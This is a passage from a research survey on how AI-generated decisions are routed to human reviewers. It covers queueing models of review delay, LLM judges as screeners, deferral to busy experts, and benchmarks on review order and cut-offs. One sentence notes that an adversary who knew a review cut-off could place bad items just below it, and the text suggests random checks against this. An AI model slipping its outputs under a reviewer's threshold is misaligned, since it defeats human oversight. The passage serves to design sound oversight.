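If both classes have the same distribution of review times, priority does not change the average wait over all claims, which remains 20 W0. With r1 = 0.8, ordinary claims are 16% of all claims but account for 79% of the total waiting time. Concentrating the waiting on a few claims may even be desirable. *Optimal Priority Assignment with Heterogeneous Waiting Costs* shows that, with two classes and a high enough load, the best rule can give the higher priority to "practically all" customers. The few given lower priority should then be those least harmed by waiting. Direct routing instead gives lower priority to claims where a wrong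 decision would do little harm. A small claim may be low-risk in that sense even though its applicant urgently needs an answer.

### Reviewers who check less under pressure

Cobham's expert gives every claim the same care however long the line is. Bartolucci and Vivo let the reviewer cut corners when that is the cheapest course. Their cut-off for checking an AI draft, θ/(κK), appeared in the previous section with θ, the loss from taking time away from the rest of the queue, as a given number. In the full model the queue determines θ:

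1. AI drafts arrive at random at a single human team, and the reviewer judges from warning signs that a draft is wrong with probability π.
2. The reviewer spends t hours on it, which lowers that probability to πe^(−κt), where κ is the rate at which checking removes risk.
3. The best t minimises θt + Kπe^(−κt), the cost of delaying others plus the expected loss from an error that escapes.
4. Escaped errors return to the same team as extra work.
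5. Review and rework together set the load, the load sets the delay that another minute of review would cause, and that delay sets θ. The solution is a value of θ that is consistent with the review times it produces.

The best review stops when a draft's remaining risk has fallen to θ/(κK). Drafts that start below this cut-off therefore get no review, and drafts that start above it still carry that much risk when the reviewer finishes.

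Bartolucci and Vivo worked out two cases, both with an arrival rate of 0.75 drafts an hour, κ = 2 and K = 2. In one case most drafts had moderate warning signs, and in the other risky drafts were more common.

| | Mostly middling drafts | More risky drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the team's time in use | 50% | 62% |
| Average wait, hours | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| Congestion cost θ | 0.426 | 1.316 |
| Review cut-off | 0.106 | 0.329 |

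A draft with a 25% chance of being wrong gets about 26 minutes of review in the first case and none in the second. For a draft with a 60% chance, review falls from 52 minutes to 18. No extra drafts arrive, and under the model's formulas average review time per draft falls from about 32 minutes to 21. But more errors escape, so average rework per draft rises from about 8 minutes to 29, which lengthens the queue. Busy periods such as the end of a quarter often bring more cases as well as harder ones, which would raise the cut-off further.

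These figures illustrate a mechanism, using parameters that were not estimated from any workplace. The equations can have several solutions, and the paper reports the least congested one. The model also assumes that the warning signs give the right probability of an error and that errors are accidental. Someone who knew the cut-off could place bad items just below it, so Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some checks random where an adversary is likely.

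Every draft in the two cases has the same K. A draft with a higher K would have a lower cut-off, which would help protect it in a busy period. But if many drafts had a high K, their reviews would raise θ for all the others.

In the same model, average review time is a poor guide to delay. In one example, a task takes an average of one hour by hand and 0.85 hours with AI, but a few AI errors come back as long repair jobs. When one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is about 0.55 hours by hand and 0.71 hours with AI. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, because the team working by hand is then close to overload. Long cases add so much delay because the wait, like W0, depends on the squared review time. A few very slow high-risk reviews can therefore delay all other claims, including high-risk ones.

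### Screening before human review

*When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models an organisation in which a human must approve every output before release. AI workers produce the outputs, which go either straight to a human, as under direct routing, or first to an LLM judge, a language model that accepts or rejects other models' work. Any output the judge or a human rejects goes back to a worker. The organisation wants as many approved outputs per hour as possible.

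In their main example, workers get 30% of outputs wrong. The judge rejects 10% of the correct outputs and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. It therefore passes 69% of all outputs, and 91% of those are correct. A hundred human reviews then yield 91 approvals, compared with 70 without screening. But the judge also discards seven correct outputs in every hundred it screens, so workers need 1.59 attempts per approved output instead of 1.43.

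Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on who is scarce. The example has five workers who each produce 20 outputs per unit of time, three judges who each screen 30, and humans who each review 10. The formulas give these ranges:

| Human reviewers | Best share of outputs sent to the judge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6.2 | 100% | Human time is the limit |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | Falls from 100% to 90% | The judges are full, so the rest goes straight to humans |
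| 7.2 to 10 | Falls from 90% to 0% | Workers are full, and redoing rejected work displaces new work |
| Above 10 | 0% | Humans can review everything |

With nine human reviewers, the best plan is to screen about 32% of outputs, which leaves most of the judges' time unused. The judges are as accurate as before, but the harm from their false rejections now outweighs the benefit of the human time they save.

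Which class of work should be judged first can also depend on whether humans or workers are scarce, even if the work and the judges stay the same. Lin and Zhang compare a class with a lenient judge, which wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs and accepts 40% of wrong ones, with a class whose strict judge has rates of 15% and 10%. After strict screening, 95% of accepted outputs are correct, against 85% after lenient screening, so the strict class should go first when humans are scarce. But 28% of the strict judge's rejections are mistakes, against 16% of the lenient judge's, so the lenient class should go first when workers are scarce. Between these two cases, the best plan splits the judges' time between the classes.

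This supports automated checks ahead of scarce reviewers, but it does not show which claims a benefits office should leave unreviewed. In the model, humans review every output before release and never make a mistake, so no plan releases a wrong output. When a human finds an error, a worker must redo the output, so the best plan avoids spending human time on such reviews. At the benefits office, however, the purpose of review is to find errors, and residual review would send experts the claims that a judge disputes. The model also assumes large teams, known error rates and, in its basic form, new attempts that are as likely to be wrong as the first.

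### Learning when to defer to busy experts

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* models a choice closer to the office's. In each round, a question arrives and a language model answers it. The system receives a confidence level for the answer and either releases the answer or sends the question to a queue for expert review. In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for releasing a wrong answer, 0.25 for sending a question to an expert, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing one review in each round, and the queue holds at most eight questions.

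If the system knew how accurate the model was at each confidence level, the best rule would be to defer whenever that accuracy fell below a cut-off that depends on the backlog. In the last round, with no questions waiting, deferring one adds an expected 0.06 in waiting costs to the 0.25 for the review, so the system should defer answers with an accuracy below 69%. With seven waiting, the total is 0.91 and the cut-off drops to 9%, so the system releases some answers that are very likely wrong.

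That result depends on every error carrying the same penalty of 1. If the penalty for an error on a high-risk item were 10, the last-round cut-off with seven items waiting would be 91%. So congestion alone does not justify releasing high-risk items unchecked, though a system that uses only the model's confidence will treat them like any other item.

In practice the system has to learn the accuracies, and only an expert's review shows whether an answer was right. It therefore gets feedback only on deferred answers, and only after they have waited for review. If early reviews happen to make answers at one confidence level look more accurate than they are, the system may stop deferring them and never get the reviews that would correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by applying the backlog rule to a cautious lower estimate of each accuracy. The estimate starts at zero,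 which favours deferral, and rises as completed reviews support a higher value.

The guarantee bounds regret, the extra loss compared with a system that knew the accuracies from the start. With J confidence levels and T rounds, regret grows roughly as J log T if every accuracy is clearly above or below its cut-offs, and at worst roughly as √(JT). Either way, regret per question approaches zero over time. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better in general. The experts in the model are always right.

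The experiments used 20 answers per question from each of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and measured confidence as the share of answers that agreed. The questions came from two mathematics sets, GSM8K and NuminaMath, and one medical multiple-choice set, MedMCQA. Each run had 100,000 rounds and used the answer keys in place of experts.

On the mathematics sets, agreement among answers was a useful sign of accuracy, and a simple method that trusted it without adjustment was generally competitive with KL-PBD. On MedMCQA, agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller. The simple method's regret there was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant that did best in all six combinations of model and question set. Methods that ignored the queue generally did much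 worse than KL-PBD when experts were slow, but did no worse when experts cleared every question before the next arrived. An office whose experts have time to spare can therefore use a fixed cut-off.

An earlier model by Lykouris and Weng covers content moderation, where posts arrive faster than moderators can read them. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, their system learns to classify posts while deciding which ones to admit to human review and in what order. It too learns only from completed reviews. Lykouris and Weng compare it with a plan that uses average arrival and review rates and in which admitted posts never wait, whereas KL-PBD's benchmark is subject to the same queue as the algorithm.

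### Deadlines and limits on the backlog

An average wait is the wrong measure when an action soon becomes irreversible. Suppose a bank's system escalates a payment that will leave the bank in ten minutes unless a human stops it. The useful figure is then the chance that a human picks it up within ten minutes. Erlang C, a formula from telephone engineering, gives that chance for a team that takes cases in order of arrival. It assumes random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, meaning many short reviews and a few long ones. With n reviewers who each complete m cases an hour and a arrivals an hour, let u = a/m and

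G = (uⁿ/n!) × n/(n − u).

The chance that a case has to wait at all is C = G/(G + the sum of uᵏ/k! for k from 0 to n − 1), and the chance that it waits longer than d hours is

C × e^(−(nm − a)d).

Five reviewers who each handle ten cases an hour can clear 50 an hour. If 40 arrive an hour, 55% have to wait and 10% wait longer than ten minutes. If volume rises 19% to 47.5 an hour, a load of 0.95, 58% wait longer than ten minutes, and human control of these payments fails more often than it works. These figures understate how often it fails, because they measure when a review starts and the reviewer still needs time to decide.

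Direct routing helps deadline cases here, but only while the flagger marks few enough of them. *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* also covers several servers with exponential service times. At a total load of 0.95, with high-risk cases contributing 0.4, those cases wait about two minutes on average instead of 21, while ordinary cases wait 35. If high-risk cases contribute 0.8, they wait five minutes and ordinary cases wait 105.

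When more work arrives than people can review, the backlog grows without limit whatever order they review it in, so the office has to limit what it admits. Lin and Zhang simulated a cap on how much work of each class the AI workers could have in progress. Their capped policy kept the queues short at every level of human staffing. A policy that sent the same shares of work to the judge without a cap approved about as many outputs, but its queues grew without bound. Before scaling, 150 tasks arrived per unit of time in the simulation, and the workers could produce at most 140 correct outputs in that time. Under the cap, the excess tasks waited at the entrance until they were abandoned, but a benefits claimant cannot reasonably abandon a claim.

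When the review queue is full, an office could instead release new claims on the automated decision alone, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* Suppose one expert has exponentially distributed reviews that average six minutes, and 20% more work arrives than the expert can do. With room for eight waiting claims, the office releases 19.9% of claims without review, and the others wait 31 minutes on average. Doubling the room to 16 lowers the released share only to 17.3% but raises the average wait to 71 minutes. No queue could bring the released share below 16.7%, because the expert can review only five of every six claims.

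A cap shared by all claims can also undo direct routing. If ordinary claims have filled the queue, the office will release the next high-risk claim unchecked, even though reviewers would have taken it before the claims already waiting. To prevent this, the office has to reserve places for high-risk claims or let them displace ordinary claims in the queue.

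## Benchmark experiments on the order of review

In a benchmark experiment, a researcher takes a fixed set of automated answers with known errors, fixes the number of reviews, and changes only the order of review. Any difference in the errors that remain then comes from the order. These experiments leave out arrivals and waiting. None of the experiments below compares pure direct routing with pure residual review, but several rank items partly by harm or reserve part of the budget for one kind of error, and so measure what an office would give up by doing the same.

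### Errors that review can repair

*Risk Is Not Review Value* tests a score that combines the chance of error with what the review would achieve:

r × c × h / q.

Here r is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer could correct it from the evidence, h is the harm it would do, and q is the cost of the review. In the paper, c is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for whether the evidence shows what needs correcting and one for whether there is a single clear correction. A wrong number copied from a table gets 1 × 1 = 1. An answer that exaggerates the scope of a finding gets 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, because the evidence may show that the answer goes too far without showing what it should say instead.

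The test set has 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, 360 of them wrong. The researchers planted every error and matched the wrong answers with correct ones in the same style. They set harm at 1 for wrong numbers and reversed directions (such as a rise reported as a fall), 2 for unsupported additions and exaggerated scope, and 3 for wrong conclusions. Every review uses the same amount of the budget.

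The paper's wrong-answer exposure ratio is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews. Its post-repair residual exposure also counts reviewed answers that stay wrong, and treats an error as repaired only if a fixed rule can derive the correction from the source. With 144 reviews, a budget of 20%, the results are:

| Order of review | Errors unreviewed | Errors left after repair |
|---|---|---|
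| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Risk alone | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Full score | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Most harmful errors first, with perfect detection | 60.0% | 97.7% |
| Repairable errors first, with perfect detection | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full score both leave at or near 60% of the 360 errors unreviewed, the lowest share possible with 144 reviews. By Gulati and Wunder's identity, the answers released without review also have nearly the same error rate, 37.8% for risk alone and 37.5% for the full score. But reviewers reach only about 43 repairable errors when they follow risk alone, compared with 102 when they follow the full score. At a 5% budget the gap is proportionally wider, with about four repairable errors reached under risk alone and 35 under the full score.

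The full score achieves this partly by giving up on the errors that are hard to repair. In one run at the 20% budget, it left these shares of each type unreviewed:

- wrong numbers, 6.7%
- reversed directions, 50%
- wrong conclusions, 62.5%
- unsupported additions, 78.3%
- exaggerated scope, 100%

Unreviewed errors account for 54.9% of the total harm when items are ranked by risk alone and 66.8% under the full score, even though the full score includes h. An office that switched from risk alone to the full score would repair more errors but leave more of the harm unreviewed. The conflict between harm and repair also appears in a comparison that used a more accurate risk score throughout. Ranking by r × c left 60.0% of errors unrepaired, the lowest possible share, and adding h raised this to 66.7%, or 24 more errors.

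The row for the most harmful errors is the closest to direct routing. It simulates an ideal version of that rule, in which every review goes to an error and the worst errors come first. Reviewers would still repair only about eight errors, because most of the reviews go to wrong conclusions, which the benchmark has no rule for repairing. This low count is mostly a result of the design, since the researchers assigned the greatest harm to a type of error they treated as unrepairable. The measure also leaves out the benefit of withholding a bad answer or passing it to someone else. At a benefits office, an expert who cannot work out the right decision can still stop a wrongful cut to a family's payment, and that may be most of the value of the review.

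The advantage of the full score depends on similar assumptions. The researchers chose the values of c by hand, and both those values and the repair rules depend on the type of planted error. No human reviewer attempted the repairs. When the researchers raised both parts of c by 0.2 for every error type, the full score left slightly more errors after repair than risk alone, 88.8% against 88.1%. Random changes of up to 0.3 in either direction preserved the advantage in 84.3% of trials. Rewording the answers to remove telltale phrases cut the advantage from 16.5 points to 7.7, so some of the ranking's success depended on the wording of planted errors. Half the answers in the main test are wrong, a far higher share than in a normal queue. With 5% wrong, the same budget leaves 55.1% of errors under the full score and 63.2% under risk alone.

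### Reversals and ties

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* uses natural errors instead of planted ones. In its HUMAINE data, people compared two AI responses on four criteria and then chose an overall winner or declared a tie. A simple rule that adds up each person's four comparisons and picks the response that is ahead produced the 26,710 verdicts mentioned earlier. Of these, 487 were directional errors, or reversals, in which the person had preferred the other response. In another 1,548, the person had declared a tie, which brings the total to 2,035 errors.

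The researchers trained a ranking on earlier data to predict which verdicts were wrong, and counted the errors that it would put in front of reviewers:

| Budget | Reviews | Reversals reached | All errors reached, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 267 | 13.1% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 534 | 27.1% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 1,335 | 42.9% | 20.2% |
| 10% | 2,671 | 59.8% | 37.3% |
| 15% | 4,006 | 70.9% | 50.1% |
| 20% | 5,342 | 76.3% | 61.3% |

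If reviewers corrected every error they saw, the miss rate at a 20% budget would be 24% for reversals and 39% for all errors. The method fits a separate ranking for each kind of error, so the two columns come from two orders of review. The 13.7% and 4.5% given earlier, which are for the paper's other trained method at a 1% budget, also come from two orders of review.

At small budgets, the gap arises because there are far more errors than reversals. With 267 reviews, even a perfect ranking could catch only 13% of the 2,035 errors, but it could catch 55% of the 487 reversals. The trained rankings found about 77 errors of any kind and 64 reversals, so the ranking with the lower percentage found slightly more of its targets per review.

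Counting does not explain the gap at 20%, where there are more than enough reviews for every error. There the reason is that reversals and ties occur in different places. The paper's counts imply this breakdown:

| The person's four comparisons | Verdicts | Reversals | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two favour one response, one favours the other, one is level | 2,222 | 263 (11.8%) | 220 (9.9%) |
| One favours a response, three are level | 4,619 | 137 (3.0%) | 832 (18.0%) |
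| Any other pattern that gives a winner | 19,869 | 87 (0.4%) | 496 (2.5%) |

Reversals are most common when the criteria conflict. Ties are most common when only one criterion separates the responses, presumably because people often consider a single small advantage too little to decide between them. An office that reviews all the conflicts in the top row checks 8.3% of the verdicts and reaches 54% of the reversals, but only 14% of the ties. A trained ranking does no better at that budget, reaching 53.8% of the reversals. Training helps when the budget is smaller. At 1%, the trained ranking reaches twice as many reversals as a random choice among the conflicts.

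The better order can therefore depend on which errors the office counts. With a 15% budget, reviewing these conflicts first reaches 57% of reversals and 29% of all errors, while reviewing the narrowest overall margins first reaches 48% and 42%. Reviewing conflicts first reaches about 45 more reversals but 299 fewer ties that were wrongly given a winner, so it is the better choice only if a reversal does at least 6.6 times as much harm as declaring a winner in place of a tie.

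These percentages measure the share of errors that reach reviewers, who may not correct all of them. The verdicts also come from a fixed sum of each person's own scores, so a language model acting as judge could make errors in other places.

### One budget for two kinds of error

An office that cares about two kinds of error could reserve part of the budget for each, as it would by capping direct routing. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested such a split on three open models. Each model answered about 6,100 numerical questions from FinQA, a dataset based on company filings. Wang called an answer confident if eight repeated attempts all agreed with it. Confident errors are dangerous because the reader gets no warning. Of every 100 answers from Qwen3-8B, about 19 were confident but wrong and another 11 were wrong but not confident. For Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers were 5 and 35.

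The experiment used two scores to flag possible errors. The output score combined the probabilities the model assigned to its own words with its judgement of whether its answer was true. The probe, like Gulati and Wunder's, used the model's internal activations. Among confident answers, the probe's score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 65% for the output score.

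The two-stage policy divides one budget between them:

1. Spend a fraction α of the reviews on the answers with the lowest output scores, which are the visibly uncertain ones.
2. Spend the rest on the remaining answers that look worst to the probe.

Wang chose α on one half of the documents and measured the results on the other half. With a 20% budget, the policies caught these shares of errors:

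| Model and kind of error | Output score | Probe | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all errors | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, confident errors | 25% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all errors | 38% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, confident errors | 11% | 26% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B, all errors | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B, confident errors | 22% | 33% | 34% |

The split did badly on Llama's confident errors because α, the share of reviews given to visibly uncertain answers, came out at 80%, which left the probe only four of every 20 reviews. Most of Llama's errors are unsure ones, so this raised the total by 1.8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. For every 100 answers, the split caught roughly 1.3 more unsure errors than the probe alone and 0.5 fewer confident ones. The split is therefore worse than the probe alone if a confident error does more than about 2.3 times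 as much harm as an unsure one. An office that reserves reviews for a dangerous class should size the reserve by the errors left in that class, because a reserve chosen for its effect on the total can end up too small.

Wang concludes that a single ranking by the probe is the simplest policy to run. Only organisations that host their own model can use it, because the probe requires access to the model's internal activations. The probe must also be retrained for each task. Moving it between FinQA and another set of financial questions reduced its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output signals. Wang tested only three small models, none of them in reasoning mode.

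Early review results can also determine whether to divide the budget at all. Tao and Jiang (2026), in *PAIRAUDIT*, tried this with software that detects attacks in network traffic. Each test included a type of attack that was absent from the training data, and reviewers could check 10% of the items. The method works as follows:

1. Begin with the items whose predictions are least certain, and propose replacing a third of them with items from outside the queue. The newcomers are items whose predictions look unusual beside those of their neighbours in the network. In the main tests, items that the detector considered harmless came first, because a missed attack is costly.
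2. Pair each newcomer with an item that it would displace, and have reviewers check pairs in random order. Both items count towards the budget.
3. Make the remaining replacements once the results give at least a 95% probability that they will correct more errors. Abandon them if that probability falls below 5%.

In four main tests, the method corrected between 80 and 790 more errors than the uncertainty queue, even though 5% to 7% of the budget went to checks that decided whether to use its proposed replacements. On one set of industrial traffic, it corrected 781 errors instead of 440, with 461 more corrections on the new attack but 121 fewer on familiar traffic. In a control test on classifying physicists by research field, the proposed replacements would have cut corrections from 1,120 to 863. Reviewers found this out within 66 checks, so an office would have lost only 23 corrections.

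An existing ranking called Trust Score corrected more errors than the method did in two of the four main tests. Tao and Jiang chose the tests retrospectively, and the new attack made up a large share of some of them, including about 35% of items in the industrial set. In another test, where the new attack made up 1% of items, the gain was 59 corrections. Every correction counted equally, so the results do not directly measure how much harm the replacements prevented.

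### Rankings that change places as the budget grows

The best order can change with the number of reviews even when the office knows exactly what each error costs. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, a level that can harm salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day costs as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. Each method then ranked days by how much a review was likely to save.

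| Share of days reviewed | Ranking with the lowest cost |
|---|---|
| 5–10% | A score trained on the weather and river measurements |
| 15–20% | Chow's rule, using the model's confidence |
| 30–50% | Selective classification, another confidence method |

An office that tests its rankings at a 10% budget and later doubles its staff may therefore need to test them again. A single score across all budgets would hide the change. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, for example, compares review pipelines by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of items reviewed. Small differences at low budgets also call for caution in this experiment. The test period had 1,208 days, so a 5% budget covers only 60 of them, and one extra missed warm day counts for more than all 60 reviews combined.

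Better detection of errors also did not guarantee a lower loss. Yu and colleagues trained a risk score on six groups of signals, including the model's confidence and the disagreement between its components. Its AUROC for errors was 0.889, compared with 0.869 for confidence alone. But when the number of reviews was not fixed in advance, the average loss per day, with each review counted as 1, was 0.567 for the trained score and 0.416 for Chow's rule. When the model predicted a cool day, the trained score had to detect any risk above 1%, because a missed warm day counted as 100. Only 1,195 days were available for learning such small risks, and the trained score sent 44% of days to reviewers, compared with 31% under Chow's rule.

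The published costs and accuracies imply that the model missed 30 warm days and raised 58 false alarms, and that the trained score sent reviewers all 30 missed days but only seven of the false alarms. Reviewers therefore saw 42% of the errors by checking 44% of the days, slightly fewer errors than a random selection would include on average. Direct routing makes the same trade, leaving no misses in the dangerous class but having little effect on overall error. Here, a single ranking that included harm produced this result without a separate flagger.

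Much of the saving required no reviewers. Without review, the model's cost was about 2.6 a day when it called a day warm only if that was the likelier outcome. Lowering that cut-off to reflect the cost of a miss reduced this to 0.596. An office should make the same adjustment before crediting its reviewers with the improvement.

### How accurate reviewers have to be

Yu and colleagues also calculated how accurate a reviewer must be for review to raise overall accuracy. As with the automatic-pass claims earlier, the reviewer must be right more often than the model on the reviewed items. For the trained score, the break-even accuracy was 93.05%. In simulations, reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

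Experts had to be so accurate because the score selected days by expected harm, and the model was already right on most of those days. Ranking by probability of error lowers the accuracy they need. In Wang's experiment, about two-thirds of the Qwen answers that the probe sent to review were wrong, so a reviewer who was right half the time would have improved on the model. The tasks are different, but the same formula applies. The more correct decisions a rule sends to experts, the more accurate they must be to avoid doing damage, and direct routing sends them many correct decisions.

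A reviewer below the break-even accuracy may still reduce harm. When simulated reviewers were right 70% of the time and the policy allowed for their mistakes, overall accuracy fell to 84.2%, but the daily cost was 1.56 instead of about 2.6, because they caught enough missed warm days to outweigh the many false alarms they added. Lowering the model's cut-off would have resulted in a lower cost than using these reviewers.

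The simulated reviewers were equally likely to be wrong on every day, which probably overstates the benefit of sending them the hardest cases.

### Simulated reviewers and missing queues

In all of these experiments, review consists of looking up a stored answer, applying a fixed repair rule or simulating a mistake at random. None of them measures how often a person notices an error or how long that takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives some idea of how much the effort put into a review could matter. In its test, AI reviewers checked AI drafts with planted defects and could look up a limited number of facts. They caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Each setting had only 25 defective drafts, and people might behave differently.

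If those rates held elsewhere, the depth of review would matter as much as its order. Suppose an office can make 90 lookups and every draft is equally likely to have a defect. It could check ten drafts thoroughly and catch every defect in them, or make one lookup in each of 90 drafts and catch almost three times as many defects. But reviewers would miss two-thirds of the defects in the 90 drafts, which is hard to accept if the drafts are high-risk. Experiments that count every reviewed error as caught cannot compare these plans.

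The experiments also hold the mix of items constant, so starvation cannot occur, and no answer loses value while it waits. Most of the ranking methods can sort the whole set before the first review begins, but a bank that must decide on each payment as it arrives has to set a cut-off in advance. On a day with more doubtful payments than usual, that cut-off uses up the review budget before the last payments arrive, even if the ranking did well on a benchmark.

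## Experiments that route by class

The rankings in those experiments scored each item separately. An office could instead send whole classes of items to its experts, such as every answer that a model marks as uncertain. This treats all items in a class alike, even if some are much more likely to be wrong than others.

### Wayfair's router

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the online retailer Wayfair uses to decide whether a photograph can be the main image of a product listing. The image must satisfy 11 rules. Some are objective, such as a ban on added text, and others need judgement, such as whether the product is the main focus.

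Each image goes either to a human or to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with extended thinking switched off or on. One budget limits the average extra spending on extended thinking, and a separate one limits the share of images that humans see.

A small neural network, the router, estimates from the image and the product text how likely each model is to be right and how likely both are to be wrong. It learned this from 6,550 images that people had already judged. It then works in this order:

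1. The human gate comes first. The router sends an image to a human if the chance that both models fail is above one cut-off, or if the better model's chance of being right is below another.
2. For every other image, the router calculates the predicted gain from reasoning, which is the reasoning model's chance of being right minus the cheap model's. The gain can be negative.
3. The router uses the reasoning model if the gain exceeds λ × ΔC, where ΔC is the extra cost of reasoning on that image and λ is the shadow price of the reasoning budget. Otherwise it uses the cheap model.

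Suppose the gate requires the better model to have at least a 50% chance of being right, and λ × ΔC is 0.05. If the cheap model has a 70% chance and the reasoning model 78%, the image goes to the reasoning model. If the chances are 90% and 91%, the cheap model decides. If they are 30% and 45%, the image goes to a human, although it has the largest predicted gain of the three. Without the gate, the router would send this image to the reasoning model and release an answer that was more likely wrong than right.

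Lyu and colleagues tested the router on 1,405 other images. They compared it with a confidence rule that sends an image to a human when neither model's stated confidence is high enough, and otherwise uses the answer with the higher confidence.

| Method | Correct | Reviewed by humans | Reasoning cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 68.0% | none | 100% |
| Reasoning model only | 69.3% | none | 0% |
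| Predicted gain without the human gate | 69.5% | none | 56.4% |
| Perfect choice between the two models | 79.1% | none | 86.6% |
| Confidence rule | 82.0% | 20.0% | 55.2% |
| Full router | 82.8% | 21.7% | 66.2% |

The router and the confidence rule are practically equal in accuracy, and their margins of error overlap. The router got about 11 more images right but used 24 more reviews, so the confidence rule would close the gap if it had those extra reviews and about half of them caught an error. The researchers chose the cut-offs for both methods on separate images, with a review limit of 20%. The router exceeded that limit on the test images, which can happen when a cut-off is fixed in advance.

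The clearer advantage is in the amount of computation, and the table probably understates it. The confidence rule needs the reasoning model's stated confidence for every image, so in practice that model would have to run on every image. But the comparison counts the model's computation only for images where the rule used its answer.

The error rates differ sharply between the images that the router sent to each destination:

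| Where the router sent the image | Images | Cheap model wrong | Reasoning model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 570 | 23.3% | 21.4% | 12.8% |
| Reasoning model | 530 | 24.9% | 20.4% | 12.5% |
| Human | 305 | 60.3% | 66.2% | 50.8% |

The reasoning model was wrong more often than the cheaper model on the images that went to humans. An office that tried the reasoning model on its hardest items before sending them to a human could therefore pay more for worse answers. Almost a quarter of the answers in Wayfair's automatic-pass class (the first row) are wrong.

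The router gets about 208 more images right than the cheap model alone, 184 through human review and 24 through reasoning. The experiment counts every reviewed image as correct, so most of this improvement depends on reviewers making no mistakes. If reviewers were right 90% of the time, the router's accuracy would be 80.7%. The assumption matters most for images that confuse both models, but it is also least realistic for them, because they tend to involve rules on which people also disagree.

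On the five rules that need judgement, the two models were wrong together on 6% to 17% of images. They were never both wrong on the six objective rules, so every error on those rules produced a disagreement between them. Wayfair might save reviewers' time by asking them only about the judgement rules and any objective rule on which the models disagree, although it would have to run both models.

The authors work for Wayfair and tested the router on one of the company's tasks. Their human gate resembles direct routing because it acts before anything else, but it is a form of residual review in that it selects images by their chance of error, regardless of harm.

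### Classes based on a model's verdict

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* supports routing by class more directly. Its language model judges each logical formula "yes", "no" or "?" (uncertain or ambiguous) and proposes a replacement for any it does not accept. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the resulting formulas were right 93% of the time after "yes", 51% after "no" and 28% after "?". A reviewer who starts with the "?" class therefore finds errors in about 72% of formulas, compared with about 7% in the "yes" class.

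Reviewers check output that the software cannot parse before they check the "?" class, although 54% of the corresponding formulas were right. This order delays the more productive "?" reviews only slightly, because fewer than 1% of outputs are unparseable.

With the best of the three models, Gemma 4 31B, reviewers needed to check about 20% of FOLIO and about 5% of MALLS to make 90% of the formulas in each dataset correct. If they had checked the original datasets in random order, they would have had to check 76% of each. The order of review explains only part of this difference, because the model had already corrected many of the formulas in MALLS. Checking 5% of MALLS can correct at most 5% of its formulas, so at least 85% must have been correct before the first review, compared with 58% in the original dataset.

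The comparison is fairer when both review orders start from new translations by the same model. To reach 90% accuracy, random review must then cover 61% of FOLIO and 29% of MALLS, while review by verdict class must cover about 23% and 9% with the best prompts. The model still makes some corrections in the second case, but much of the remaining gap should come from the review order.

The benefit depends on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini, reviewers who started from the original formulas and used the best prompts had to check 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS. Two prompts that told Gemma to be more suspicious each gave a worse review order on average than a neutral prompt. One told it to answer "?" whenever it had doubts, and the other told it to presume a formula wrong until it had searched for flaws. Both probably moved correct formulas into the classes that reviewers see first, which is the same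 problem as false flags under direct routing.

The study simulates a reviewer who corrects every error. It compares the verdict order with random order and with checking the longest items first, but not with ranking by a confidence score. It therefore shows that the classes are informative, but not that they are better than a score.

### One score for every class

*READY or Not* tests the opposite policy. Sixteen AI systems each answered questions about 750 patient cases, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and two kinds of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity. Each system stated its confidence, and the same confidence cut-off was used for all four answers to determine which cases would go to a clinician.

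This cut-off ignores the large differences in success rate between the answers, and relies on the weak ranking within each class described earlier.

The experiment fixes a reliability target and looks for the fewest reviews that meet it, instead of fixing the number of reviews. It assumes that clinicians resolve 90% of the cases they receive. The researchers chose each cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the lower end of its margin of error met the target.

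On the first half, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 72.8%. To pass at a target of 76%, Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.681 against 0.601). GPT-5.4's weaker ranking also required better reviewers. Its policy would fail if clinicians resolved fewer than about 81% of the cases sent to them, while Sonnet 5's would pass at 68%.

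A confidence score can be nearly as coarse as a class. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values. On the first half of the cases, no cut-off achieved the required reliability without full review, so the model's policy sent every case to clinicians. Some Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, and the score cannot rank those cases against each other.

### When a whole class should come first

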